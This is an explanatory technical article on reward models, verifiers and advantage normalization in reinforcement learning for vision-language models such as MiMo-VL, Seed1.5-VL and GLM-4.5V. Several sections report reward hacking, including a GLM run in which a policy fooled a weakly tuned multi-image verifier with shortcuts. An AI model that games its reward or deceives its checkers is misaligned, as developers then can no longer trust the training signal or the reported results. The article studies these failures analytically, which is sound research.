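Xiaomi trained two Bradley-Terry reward models, one for text-only queries and one for queries with images. It initialized the first from its language model MiMo-7B and the second from MiMo-VL-7B. According to the *MiMo-VL Technical Report*, the queries came from public instruction datasets and Xiaomi's own writers. The team grouped similar queries to keep the set varied, and balanced it between Chinese and English and between tests of helpfulness and harmlessness.

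MiMo-VL-7B and several other strong models answered each query, and an "advanced VLM" that Xiaomi doesn't name ranked the answers in pairs. Using a model makes ranking inexpensive, but the reward model trained on those rankings learns to miss the same errors the ranking model misses. If the ranking model doesn't mark down a description of a market scene for mentioning a dog that isn't there, the reward model learns not to either.

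A capable model's judgments don't automatically match the preferences a developer wants to teach. In *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the labels in a preference dataset 67.8% of the time when it reasoned before choosing, while models trained on that dataset agreed 73–74% of the time. Xiaomi's ranking model was probably much stronger than Llama 3.1 8B, but the team doesn't report how often people agreed with it.

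The evaluation doesn't settle the question either. Xiaomi compared its models with others on real user prompts and computed Elo ratings, which rank models by their wins and losses. Reinforcement learning raised MiMo-VL-7B's rating by just over 22 points. On the usual Elo scale, the trained model would win about 53% of comparisons with its earlier version. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, with controls for style, so the gain shows that another model slightly preferred the new answers. The training run also included all the verifiable rewards, which may have produced part of the gain.

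### Using the same queries twice

Xiaomi trained the reward models and the policy on the same queries to limit reward hacking. A reward model is most reliable on material like its training data. If the preference data contained no medical scans but the policy's queries did, the reward model's scores for descriptions of scans would be little more than guesses, and the policy could learn to exploit them. Sharing the queries prevents this mismatch. Some of the ranked answers also came from MiMo-VL-7B itself, which helps because the policy's first rollouts will resemble them.

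This protection weakens as the policy changes. After many updates, the policy's answer to a familiar query may look unlike anything in the preference data. The reward model may also have memorized details of the preferred answers. If the preferred description of the market happened to begin with the weather, the reward model could favor any description of that photograph that mentions the weather. Reusing the query could then train the policy to mention it.

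Reusing queries also means that each new query for the policy needs a new set of ranked answers, which is affordable when a model does the ranking but expensive when people do. Because the reward model has been trained on all the policy's training queries, the developer has to hold out other queries to test whether it generalizes. Xiaomi reports no comparison between reused and fresh queries, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

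ByteDance also took its open-ended training prompts from its preference data, but for a different reason. It had found that the range of prompts strongly affected the results, and it wanted the training prompts to cover the same range as the preference data.

### ByteDance's human ratings and synthetic rankings

ByteDance asked people to compare several responses to each prompt on a five-point scale. Its best in-house models generated the responses. Filters removed responses that were too similar and balanced the lengths of the rest. Otherwise, the better responses might usually be longer, and the reward model could learn to score length. The annotators also chose the response that would need the least editing, and marked and explained problems such as invented details.

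To save time, ByteDance collected these preferences by giving annotators a ranking from its latest reward model as a starting point. Some annotators may have accepted a ranking they would not have chosen themselves. If so, that model's mistakes would carry over into the next one.

ByteDance added synthetic rankings for prompts that do have a known answer and that ask for a set format, such as a line beginning "Final Answer:". A model wrote several responses to each prompt, and existing vision-language models checked them. The ranking has three levels:

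1. correct and well formatted
2. wrong but well formatted
3. wrong and badly formatted

The list doesn't include correct answers in the wrong format, so these rankings teach the reward model to value both correctness and format, but not directly which matters more. The difference between the second and third levels also teaches it to prefer a well-formatted wrong answer to a badly formatted one, which resembles the effect of a separate format reward.

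ByteDance avoided the simpler method of making such data by inserting mistakes into good answers. Earlier studies had found that reward models trained on such edits learn to recognize the traces of editing and do poorly on natural mistakes.

### Comparing two answers in both orders

ByteDance's reward model is a vision-language model that receives a prompt and two responses and outputs a token indicating which response is better. Mahan and colleagues call this a generative reward model because the preference comes from the model's next-token probabilities, without an extra scoring layer. The model doesn't have to place every answer on a single scale, so it could in principle represent the circular preference among short, detailed and poetic descriptions.

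Such models often favor a response because of its position. ByteDance therefore runs each comparison twice, with the responses in both orders. Xu and colleagues, whose method ByteDance adopted, calculate the reward for answer y against reference answer y* as

r = ½ × [P(yes, y is better than y*) + P(no, y* is not better than y)]

Suppose the reward model gives an 80% probability that the policy's answer is better when that answer comes first, and a 60% probability that the reference is not better when the reference comes first. The reward is the average of the two, 0.7.

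The averaging cancels a constant preference for one position. If the two answers are identical and the model picks whichever comes first 60% of the time, the two terms are 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward is 0.5, as it should be for a tie.

Xu and colleagues also reduced the bias during training by putting both orders of every pair in the same batch and adding a small penalty for inconsistent verdicts. Some bias remained on unfamiliar prompts, where accuracy was 74.4% in one order and 70.5% in the other.

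### What the reference answer adds

During reinforcement learning, the reference is either a known good answer or the best of several answers from the model as it was before this stage. The reward is the estimated probability that the new answer is better than the reference.

Using the chance of beating a reference answer as the reward limits how much the policy can gain by pushing one feature to an extreme. Under the Bradley-Terry model, moving from level with the reference to 1 point ahead raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 73%, while moving from 3 points ahead to 4 raises it only from 95% to 98%. ByteDance's PPO can preserve this flattening, but GRPO's normalization would partly undo it.

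The reference also has to be good, and about equally good from prompt to prompt. Xu and colleagues trained a small model with different references and measured its average score on an internal test:

| Reference answer | Score after training |
|---|---|
| One random answer | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Oddly, the worst of five answers worked better than a random one. The researchers say this is because random answers vary more in quality, so a reward of 0.7 means something different on each prompt. The decline after 30 probably has another cause. A Bradley-Terry model picked the best answer, and with more candidates it is more likely to pick one that it overrates. The differences are small, though, and some may be noise.

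An answer can score higher than the reference and still be worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-only run at ByteDance in which adding five million prompts to the original one million brought no improvement. On about 90% of the new prompts, the policy's answers scored above 0.5, which meant that the reward model rated them above the references. When the researchers read these answers, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. This reward hacking was more common and more severe in answers with higher scores.

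They responded by keeping only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores. This raised a large model's average on a hard test set from 34.0 to 35.1. Keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results.

### Choosing prompts the reward model can rank

For Seed1.5-VL, ByteDance generated several responses to each prompt, scored them with the reward model, and dropped the prompt if the gap between the highest and the mean reward was below a threshold. If four responses score 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, the gap is only 0.03. The reward model barely distinguishes between them, so training on that prompt would mostly reinforce noise.

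The rule treats good and bad outliers differently. Scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 give a gap of 0.6, while scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a gap of 0.2. The filter therefore favors prompts on which one answer scores well above the rest, and these leave the policy more room to improve.

A large gap shows that the reward model clearly separates the answers, but it may rank them wrongly. The answer that scores 0.9 could be the only good one, or the only one that contains a pattern the reward model overrates. The findings of Shen and colleagues make the second possibility a serious one. Early in training, ByteDance also used fewer of the prompts on which the reward and the policy's distance from its starting point both rose quickly. It took the quick rise as a sign that the prompts were easy, but a policy that has found a trick could produce the same rise, so this step may also catch some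 cases of overrated answers.

### How generative models compare with Bradley-Terry

ByteDance found its generative reward model more robust and better overall than a Bradley-Terry model, which scores each response alone, but gave no figures for Seed1.5-VL. The text-only studies it built on partly support this. Xu and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 262,000 human comparisons. The generative model was right on 69.5% of test pairs with familiar prompts and 74.4% of those with unfamiliar prompts, against 65.8% and 70.9% for the Bradley-Terry model. The two were about equal on RewardBench, an easier public test. Mahan and colleagues found similar accuracy on familiar tasks and a clear advantage for generative models on unfamiliar ones.

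The evidence for images is more mixed. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model on the same multimodal preferences and tested them on two benchmarks where the model picks the better of two responses, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Reward model | Parameters | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 4 billion | 61.2% | 71.2% |
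| Generative | 4 billion | 60.5% | 69.3% |
| Bradley-Terry | 8 billion | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Generative | 8 billion | 66.6% | 76.2% |
| Generative, trained in stages | 8 billion | 75.9% | 80.5% |

Bradley-Terry scored slightly higher at the smaller size and slightly lower at the larger one. The training data mattered much more than the type of model. The model in the last row trained first on 400,000 text-only comparisons, then on 20,000 in which captions replaced the images or videos, and finally on 20,000 with the originals. Without the text-only stage, its score on VL-RewardBench fell from 75.9% to 68.8%. Without the final stage it was still 72.6%, so a model can learn from text much of what makes one answer better than another.

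The same tests show how reliably a model can rank answers without being trained to do so. GPT-4o, which Xiaomi used to judge its Elo comparisons, chose the better response in only 62.4% of cases on VL-RewardBench and 74.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. The newer Gemini 3 Pro reached 73.4% and 91.1%.

The reference answer may affect resistance to reward hacking more than the type of reward model does. Shen and colleagues tracked test scores during training and found that they rose throughout on tasks scored by verifiers. When a generative model used a known correct answer as the reference, scores rose until about step 2,800. When its reference was the best of several answers, scores rose until about step 2,100 and then fell, and a Bradley-Terry model did no better. The tasks also differed, so the reference may not explain the whole gap. But the generative model's advantage is least certain for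 open-ended requests, because they have no known correct answer.

The other developers nevertheless use generative reward models for later models. Zhipu combines them with rules and outcome reward models for GLM-5, and Moonshot uses them for Kimi K2.5.

### Scoring an answer without the image

For GLM-4.1V-Thinking and GLM-4.5V, Zhipu used what it calls a text-based reward model to score answers on instruction following and fluency. Zhipu doesn't explain whether "text-based" means that the model receives no image or only that it evaluates written answers. It also doesn't describe the preferences behind the scores.

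A scorer without the image can still detect that an answer has ten sentences when the user asked for three, is in the wrong language, or contradicts itself. It would need the image to detect that a description mentions lemons when the market stall sells oranges, or that it leaves out a step that a blind friend might trip over.

Suppose four descriptions of the photograph are equally fluent and follow the instructions equally well, but only one is accurate. A scorer that sees only the text has no basis for scoring the accurate one higher. If the inaccurate descriptions are more vivid, it may score those higher, and training would then encourage the policy to invent details. The instruction "describe the picture in detail" adds to the risk, because an answer with invented details follows it better than an accurate answer that says the background is blurred.

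Zhipu's verifiers for charts, text recognition and grounding reward accurate perception, and some of that accuracy may carry over to descriptions. A developer could also give the scorer a caption, as Wang and colleagues did in their second stage. The scorer could then tell that the lemons were wrong if the caption mentioned oranges, but it would miss mistakes about anything the caption left out.

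ByteDance and Xiaomi avoid this problem by using reward models that take images as input. These models can catch invented details but may miss some, so ByteDance also trained its reward model on caption pairs designed to reduce them.

### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that choosing the reward model that agrees best with the preference data can be a mistake. They trained judges of five sizes to compare short stories and then used each judge to train a policy. Some judges reasoned before choosing, while others gave only a verdict. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the labels and rated the finished policies.

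The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating. More training could also make a judge less useful. A policy trained with a reasoning judge at 79.2% accuracy was better than one trained with a later version of the same judge at 82.3%.

One possible reason is that the accuracy test used stories written by people, while the policy soon writes stories of a different kind. A judge that is accurate on human-written stories can be unreliable on the policy's. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that a verdict-only judge resisted hacking better on math problems, and it somewhat supports ByteDance's choice of a reward model that answers without reasoning.

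The result is far from conclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the large judge that rated the policies was a verdict-only model, so it may have shared the preferences of the judges that won. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the verdict-only side in 42, close to an even split.

A policy could also get a high rating despite an obvious fault. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge opened with the same line. Someone reading twenty of them in a row would notice the repetition immediately, but each story might look fine when compared with one other, and a reward model that scores answers one prompt at a time can't penalize the repetition.

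## Combining the rewards in one training run

A single batch may contain the triangle question, a request to locate a cup in a photograph and a request to describe a street market. A math verifier scores the first answer, an IoU calculation the second and a reward model the third. All three rewards change the same network, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give each. Technical settings, such as the number of rollouts per question and the formula for the advantage, also affect this weighting, though less obviously.

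### Sending each response to the right scorer

Xiaomi uses a reward router to select the rule or reward model that matches each question's task type. According to the *MiMo-VL Technical Report*, the reward models run as separate services that the training software contacts over HTTP. Each rule or reward model returns a score from 0 to 1.

ByteDance shuffles its prompts so that each batch mixes general prompts, which go to the reward model, with verifiable ones. It runs the verifiers in separate processes so that a crash in one doesn't stop the whole run. Verifiers can crash because the policy's output is uncontrolled. For example, a huge nested formula could make an algebra library run out of memory.

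Moonshot takes a greater risk because it executes programs that the policy writes. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restarts automatically after a failure. The sandbox can start 120 containers per second on a 16-core machine, compared with 27 for Docker, the standard tool.

Isolation keeps the run going, but the developer still has to choose a reward for a response whose verifier failed. A reward of 0 could penalize a correct answer, while a positive default could teach the policy to crash the verifier. Excluding the response from its group avoids both problems.

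Mixed batches also contain inputs and responses of very different lengths, since a video uses far more tokens than a geometry figure. Zhipu's software distributes the rollouts so that each processor gets a similar amount of work, then packs several into each sequence of about 32,000 tokens. Better packing halved the training computation time.

### How much of the batch each domain gets

Zhipu fixes each domain's share in advance, based on pilot runs that also measured how difficult each domain was and how many tokens the training would need. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* doesn't list the shares. It recommends large batches for mixed training because they improve long-term performance.

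Small domains may be one reason. If a domain supplies 5% of the questions, a batch of 64 contains about three of them on average, and about one batch in 27 contains none. A batch of 512 contains about 26, so the domain influences every update.

ByteDance samples only one response to each general prompt but four or eight to each verifiable one, because harder prompts need more exploration. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, eight responses have a 57% chance of including a correct one. This sampling also shifts the balance toward verifiable prompts, which would supply 80% to 89% of the responses in a batch with equal numbers of each type.

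ByteDance trains on 4,096 rollouts per round, split into eight mini-batches with one training step each, and clips changes in a token's probability at 20%.

### Why the scale of a reward matters

Zhipu and Xiaomi use GRPO, which subtracts each group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, while Moonshot only subtracts the mean. The table applies both methods to two groups of predicted boxes, scored by IoU, and one group of math answers.

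| Rewards in the group | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Rewards minus their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.112 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.15, −0.05, +0.05, +0.15 |
| 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 | 0.0112 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.015, −0.005, +0.005, +0.015 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 |

GRPO treats the two groups of boxes alike, while Moonshot's method gives the second group weights one-tenth as large as the first group's. But Moonshot's method also gives the math answers weights at least 33 times as large as those of the nearly equal boxes, so a domain with widely spread rewards can dominate a batch. GRPO's division prevents this by giving every group whose rewards vary the same overall spread of advantages.

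The division also makes some of Xiaomi's scaling redundant. If Xiaomi left IoU as a percentage, from 0 to 100, the GRPO advantages would be the same as on a scale from 0 to 1. A nonlinear conversion does change the advantages, and Bradley-Terry scores may need one because they have no fixed range. Suppose three answers score 0, 1 and 4. Without conversion, their advantages are about −0.98, −0.39 and +1.37. If the developer first applies the function 1/(1 + e^−score), the rewards become 0.50, 0.73 and 0.98, and the advantages become −1.21, −0.03 and +1.24, which moves the middle answer from clearly below average to almost exactly average.

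For right-or-wrong rewards, the division mainly changes how much questions of different difficulty count. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that GRPO's update for one question is

standard deviation × (average direction for correct rollouts − average direction for wrong rollouts)

A rollout's direction is the change to the network that would make that rollout more likely. If correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, GRPO's update for a question is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average directions of correct and incorrect rollouts. If GRPO subtracted the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, the standard deviation in this formula would be squared. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.5 if four answers are correct and 0.33 if only one is. If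 the difference in directions is the same for both questions, GRPO gives the harder question 66% of the weight of the evenly split one, while subtracting only the mean gives it 44%.

Bay and Yearick calculated from the success rates on 215,608 math problems that the division raises the share of training devoted to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simplified simulation, GRPO made progress on the hardest problems, while the version without the division stalled. The division can therefore help when the verifier is accurate.

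### When the differences are mostly noise

Dividing by the group's standard deviation is riskier for graded rewards. Suppose imprecise reference boxes add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each IoU. GRPO would give the same advantages to the group with IoUs from 0.80 to 0.83 and the group with IoUs from 0.10 to 0.40, even though noise would account for about 80% of the variance in the first and less than 1% in the second.

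*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a fixed amount of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the reward variance. This variance is 100 times smaller in the group of nearly equal boxes, so the minimum error is 100 times higher.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on text-only tasks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 user prompts with a reward model that scores each answer separately. Removing the division raised Llama's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative writing test. On math problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. This suggests that Xiaomi's division may do more harm on open-ended answers than on math, though nobody has run this comparison on MiMo-VL.

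Very small standard deviations can also make training unstable. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that they caused occasional sharp spikes in GRPO's updates when training agents to operate phones. Setting a lower limit on the divisor reduced the spikes.

Another option is to divide by a running average of the standard deviations across questions. A group with nearly equal rewards would then get small advantages. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) used this method to train a vision model, but the difference from GRPO was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. In a batch with several domains, one shared average would bring back the imbalance between math answers and boxes, so each domain would need its own average.

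Scale also causes a problem when a single response earns several rewards. Suppose one reward has a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.01, while another has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Their weighted standard deviations are 0.007 and 0.09, so the second reward causes most of the variation in the total despite its smaller weight. *GroundAnything* (2026) avoids this for its box rewards by normalizing each one within the group, applying weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and normalizing the sum again. The weights then control each reward's influence as intended, but normalization can still magnify trivial differences in either reward.

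As with format rewards, a small weight does little to limit a bonus's influence if the other rewards don't vary. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) added a bonus with a limited range to the training of text-based agents, but the bonus could still dominate the advantages after normalization. Changing its weight over a tenfold range didn't consistently reduce the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting.

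### One critic for both kinds of reward

In ByteDance's PPO, a single critic predicts the rewards from both the reward model and the verifiers. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* explains that this is possible because both kinds of reward run from 0 to 1.

If the reward model instead used a scale from 0 to 10, a critic's prediction that was off by a fifth of the range would have an error of 2 for a general prompt but only 0.2 for a verifiable one. Critics are usually trained to minimize squared error, so the first error would count 100 times as much. Training would mainly improve the critic's predictions of the reward model's scores, and general prompts would also produce much larger advantages for the policy.

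However, a common range doesn't guarantee equal influence. If the reward model gives most answers between 0.5 and 0.7 and the critic predicts 0.6, most advantages fall between −0.1 and +0.1. If the policy solves the triangle question a quarter of the time, an accurate critic predicts 0.25 at the start of the response, so a correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Verifiable prompts can therefore have more influence per rollout, as well as more rollouts.

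ByteDance initializes the critic with the reward model's weights, since the reward model has already learned to recognize good answers. But the reward model compares two finished answers, while the critic has to predict the reward of a single response as the policy writes it. ByteDance therefore trains the critic for 100 warm-up steps on rollouts from the fine-tuned model. Without this warm-up, the critic might predict a reward of 0.2 for a prompt on which most answers earn 0.6. Even mediocre answers would then earn much more than predicted, and training would reinforce them.

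### How far the policy may move

The developers also disagree about the KL penalty.

| Model | KL penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | Measured from the policy at the start of each iteration | Part of its mirror descent algorithm |
| Seed1.5-VL | Weight of 0.00001 for general prompts and 0 for verifiable ones | Limits reward hacking on general prompts and allows exploration on verifiable ones |
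| MiMo-VL | None | Follows the method of Xiaomi's earlier text model |
| GLM-4.1V and GLM-4.5V | None | The penalty held back the model's abilities |

ByteDance's distinction makes sense because, unlike a reward model, a program that checks whether an answer is 40 degrees works equally well however far the policy has moved. But ByteDance's penalty is very small. It would be only 0.01 even if the KL divergence added up to 1,000 over a whole response. It also applies only to general prompts, although changes the policy learns on verifiable prompts can affect all its answers.

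The GLM-V Team found that KL divergence usually rises faster in vision-language models than in text-only ones. When the team used a KL penalty to slow the rise, the model's capabilities suffered noticeably, so it removed the penalty. The team gives no figures for this comparison. Zhipu and Xiaomi both train with reward models and no KL penalty, so they depend more on the reward models being hard to exploit.

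Moonshot's penalty limits how far the policy moves in each iteration. If training solved the iteration's objective exactly, each response would get a new probability proportional to

old probability × e^(r/τ)

Here r is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy answers 40 degrees in 25% of its rollouts. One iteration would raise this to about 48% with τ = 1, or to 71% with a weaker penalty of τ = 0.5. The next iteration uses the new policy as its reference, so the penalty slows the policy's movement but doesn't keep it near its starting point. Two iterations at τ = 1 would also reach 71%.

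The formula also shows why Moonshot needs a consistent reward scale. Giving 10 points instead of 1 for a correct answer would have the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing τ by ten. *Kimi k1.5* avoids this problem for correctness by scoring answers 0 or 1 on every task.

### Intern-S1 and more than 1,000 tasks

Intern-S1, an open model for scientific work from Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses a similar system called Mixture-of-Rewards for more than 1,000 tasks. Most of the tasks are computer-generated puzzles and science problems with their own checking programs. For other questions with known answers, rules and a judge model give a reward of 0 or 1. A separate reward model scores open-ended answers against a reference answer from another strong model.

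Like Zhipu, the developers first trained on each domain separately. They then set each domain's share of the data based on its difficulty and how quickly the model learned it. During the main run, they generated extra responses, discarded groups that were all correct or all wrong, and stopped generating once the batch was full.

This kind of filtering can change the planned mix. Suppose two domains each supply half of the questions, but 80% of the groups are usable in one and only 40% in the other. The first domain will then fill two thirds of the final batch. A developer who wants equal shares has to fill each domain's quota separately.

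Intern-S1's algorithm also handles advantages differently, imitating responses with a positive advantage, as in supervised fine-tuning, and making the others less likely. A response slightly above average can therefore count as much as one far above it. To limit instability, the developers skip unusually large updates, which removes about 3% of the training samples. They retain a KL penalty to keep the responses varied, but apply it only to selected tokens.

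## How one weak verifier can collapse a whole run

In a mixed run, questions from every domain update the same network, so a scoring mistake in one domain can affect answers in another. The GLM-V Team published curves from a run where this seems to have happened.

### The run that failed

The policy trained on several domains at once. The team had carefully tuned the verifier for science and math, but not those for the two catch-all domains of other questions, one for single images and one for multiple images.

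According to *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, rewards rose in both neglected domains, for different reasons. On single-image questions, the policy adjusted its outputs in ways that raised a noisy reward without improving accuracy. On multi-image questions, it found shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the verifier.

After step 150, the science reward stopped growing, although its verifier was sound. The overall benchmark score declined, and scores dropped sharply on MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, which all test science or math with images, the domain this verifier covered.

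The drop on the three benchmarks is better evidence of damage than the stalled reward, which would prove little by itself. The reward may have stalled because the policy had mastered many of its science questions, as it did early in the team's pilot run, and had little reward left to gain. But mastering the training questions would not make benchmark scores fall.

### How the damage could spread

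The team doesn't explain how a flaw in one domain reached another, so any explanation is an inference. One likely explanation is that it begins when the policy tries a rare trick on a question it can't solve.

Suppose the policy gives a vague answer to such a question in 2% of its rollouts. A group of eight then contains at least one vague answer about 15% of the time. If the verifier accepts only that answer, it gets an advantage of +2.65, like any lone success, and each of the others gets −0.38. A lone success in a group of G rollouts gets √(G − 1), which is +3.87 in a group of 16.

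Once seven of the eight rollouts use the trick, training discourages genuine attempts to solve the problem. If the eighth rollout reasons carefully but ends in a wrong number, it gets an advantage of −2.65.

These updates change weights that the policy also uses for science questions. Training that makes vague endings more likely after a question about several photographs could also make them slightly more likely after a physics question. The science verifier would reject a vague ending, but under GRPO a rejection has an effect only if another rollout in the group succeeds. Training would therefore correct vague endings least on the hardest science questions, where all the rollouts are most likely to fail.

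Two of Zhipu's other choices may have helped the trick spread. Zhipu trains without a KL penalty, so nothing pulls the policy back toward its starting point. It also favors groups split evenly between accepted and rejected answers, and a question has that split when half of its rollouts use a successful trick. The team doesn't say whether it used this selection in the failed run.

Other experiments confirm that training on one task can change performance on another. When the GLM-V Team trained only on GUI tasks, scores improved in every domain it tested. But a noisy reward on one task can also lower scores on another. Gupta and Joshi report that after Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on math with an uncorrected noisy reward, its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

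### Whether a slight weakness is enough

The experiment doesn't establish the GLM-V Team's conclusion that even a slight weakness in the reward for one capability can collapse the entire process. The team blames the collapse on the multi-image verifier, but two verifiers were weak at the same time. Repairing each one in turn and repeating the run could have separated their effects, but the team's account of the experiment includes no such run.

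The account also includes no repeated runs, so it doesn't establish how often the same verifiers would cause a collapse. This is a serious gap because the team acknowledges that, in its early experiments, minor changes to the setup could greatly alter how deeply the model reasoned or the style of its output.

The team also doesn't report how often either verifier was wrong, so it is unclear whether the weakness was slight. A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers and one that accepts 40% could both be described as "not finely tuned". The vague answers that the team describes elsewhere don't resolve this, because they come from pilot experiments and appeared only after more than 500 iterations, while the damage here began around step 150.

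The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a flaw in the verifier can do great harm even if it causes few errors at first, at least in text-only arithmetic. In controlled experiments by Egashira and colleagues, training could collapse even when the verifier initially accepted very few wrong answers. Whether training collapses depends on the kind of error.

### Why random rewards sometimes help

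Some studies seem to contradict Zhipu's warning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether the answer was correct. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers.

This is surprising because a random reward is as likely to give a rollout a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should cancel out over many rollouts.

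*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Rare tokens also reach their limit sooner. Random rewards could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in a style similar to computer code. If this explanation is right, random rewards should do much less under Xiaomi's algorithm, which doesn't clip.

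Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful. Clipping makes the policy more certain of its usual choices, but they found that this alone doesn't guarantee better answers. They also saw gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models.

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B or made it worse. Gupta and Joshi note that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for the Llama model. On a new benchmark that neither model could have memorized, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious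 Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that training with spurious rewards switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

The starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the standard chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking, sharply reduced the accuracy of the Qwen base models. Part of the gain could therefore come from the model getting used to the template.

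*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a broader explanation, that random updates sometimes reinforce useful behavior the prompt already brings out. It trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a math problem, even though there was no problem to solve.

The cause remains in dispute, but none of these explanations conflicts with what happened to GLM. Zhipu's multi-image verifier favored certain answers, and the policy learned to produce them. A reward assigned by coin toss doesn't favor vague answers, so the policy can't learn to raise its reward by giving them.

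### How much noise training tolerates

More realistically, a verifier is right most of the time but makes random mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that such mistakes mainly slow learning as long as J (1 minus the two error rates) is above zero. Experiments on programming tasks matched this boundary.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how the pattern of random errors affects training. They trained two language models to write short Python programs, checked each program with three tests, and flipped about 10% of the test results in four ways. One of the models, GLM4 9B, is from the same family as the language model inside GLM-4.1V-Thinking. The table gives the best score on held-out problems, where 1 is perfect.

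| Which results flip together | GLM4 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (correct rewards) | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| All results for a group of rollouts | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.893 |
| All results for one rollout | 0.866 | 0.864 |
| Each result separately | 0.875 | 0.854 |

Flipping a whole group does little harm because it reverses every advantage exactly. If this happens 20% of the time, each advantage is on average 60% of its correct value (80% minus 20%) and still points in the right direction.

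Flipping rewards separately can create false successes. In a simpler case, each rollout has a single right-or-wrong reward. If all eight rollouts are wrong and each reward has its own 10% chance of flipping, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong answer earns a reward. If the whole group flips together instead, all eight earn 1 and the advantages remain zero.

With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B stayed within one point of its normal score at error rates up to 20%, and lost about two points at 30%. But these measurements are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and most of the other settings in the table had only one or two runs.

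Models also differ in how many wrong rewards they can tolerate. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J is still 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning. Multimodal models also differ widely in how many wrong labels they can tolerate, so we can't infer a safe error rate for GLM from text-only results.

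Wrong reference answers are more harmful than random flips. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues used supposedly wrong answers as references. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that at least 16% of these were correct. Zhu and Kang removed them and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. The model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct references, and about the same as when rewarded only for the answer format.

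Using random whole numbers as the references was even worse, leaving the model well below its starting score. Unlike with random rewards, a response earns a reward only if it matches a number that is almost always wrong. The verifier therefore rejects nearly every correct answer and accepts a few wrong ones, so J falls slightly below zero.

Ordinary labeling mistakes also hurt training. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

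A wrong reference answer is the same every time its question appears, so the policy can learn it. But learning that the answer to one question is 17 doesn't teach the policy a trick that works on other questions. Accuracy therefore fell gradually in these experiments as the share of wrong references rose, with a loss of 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%.

### Errors the policy can exploit

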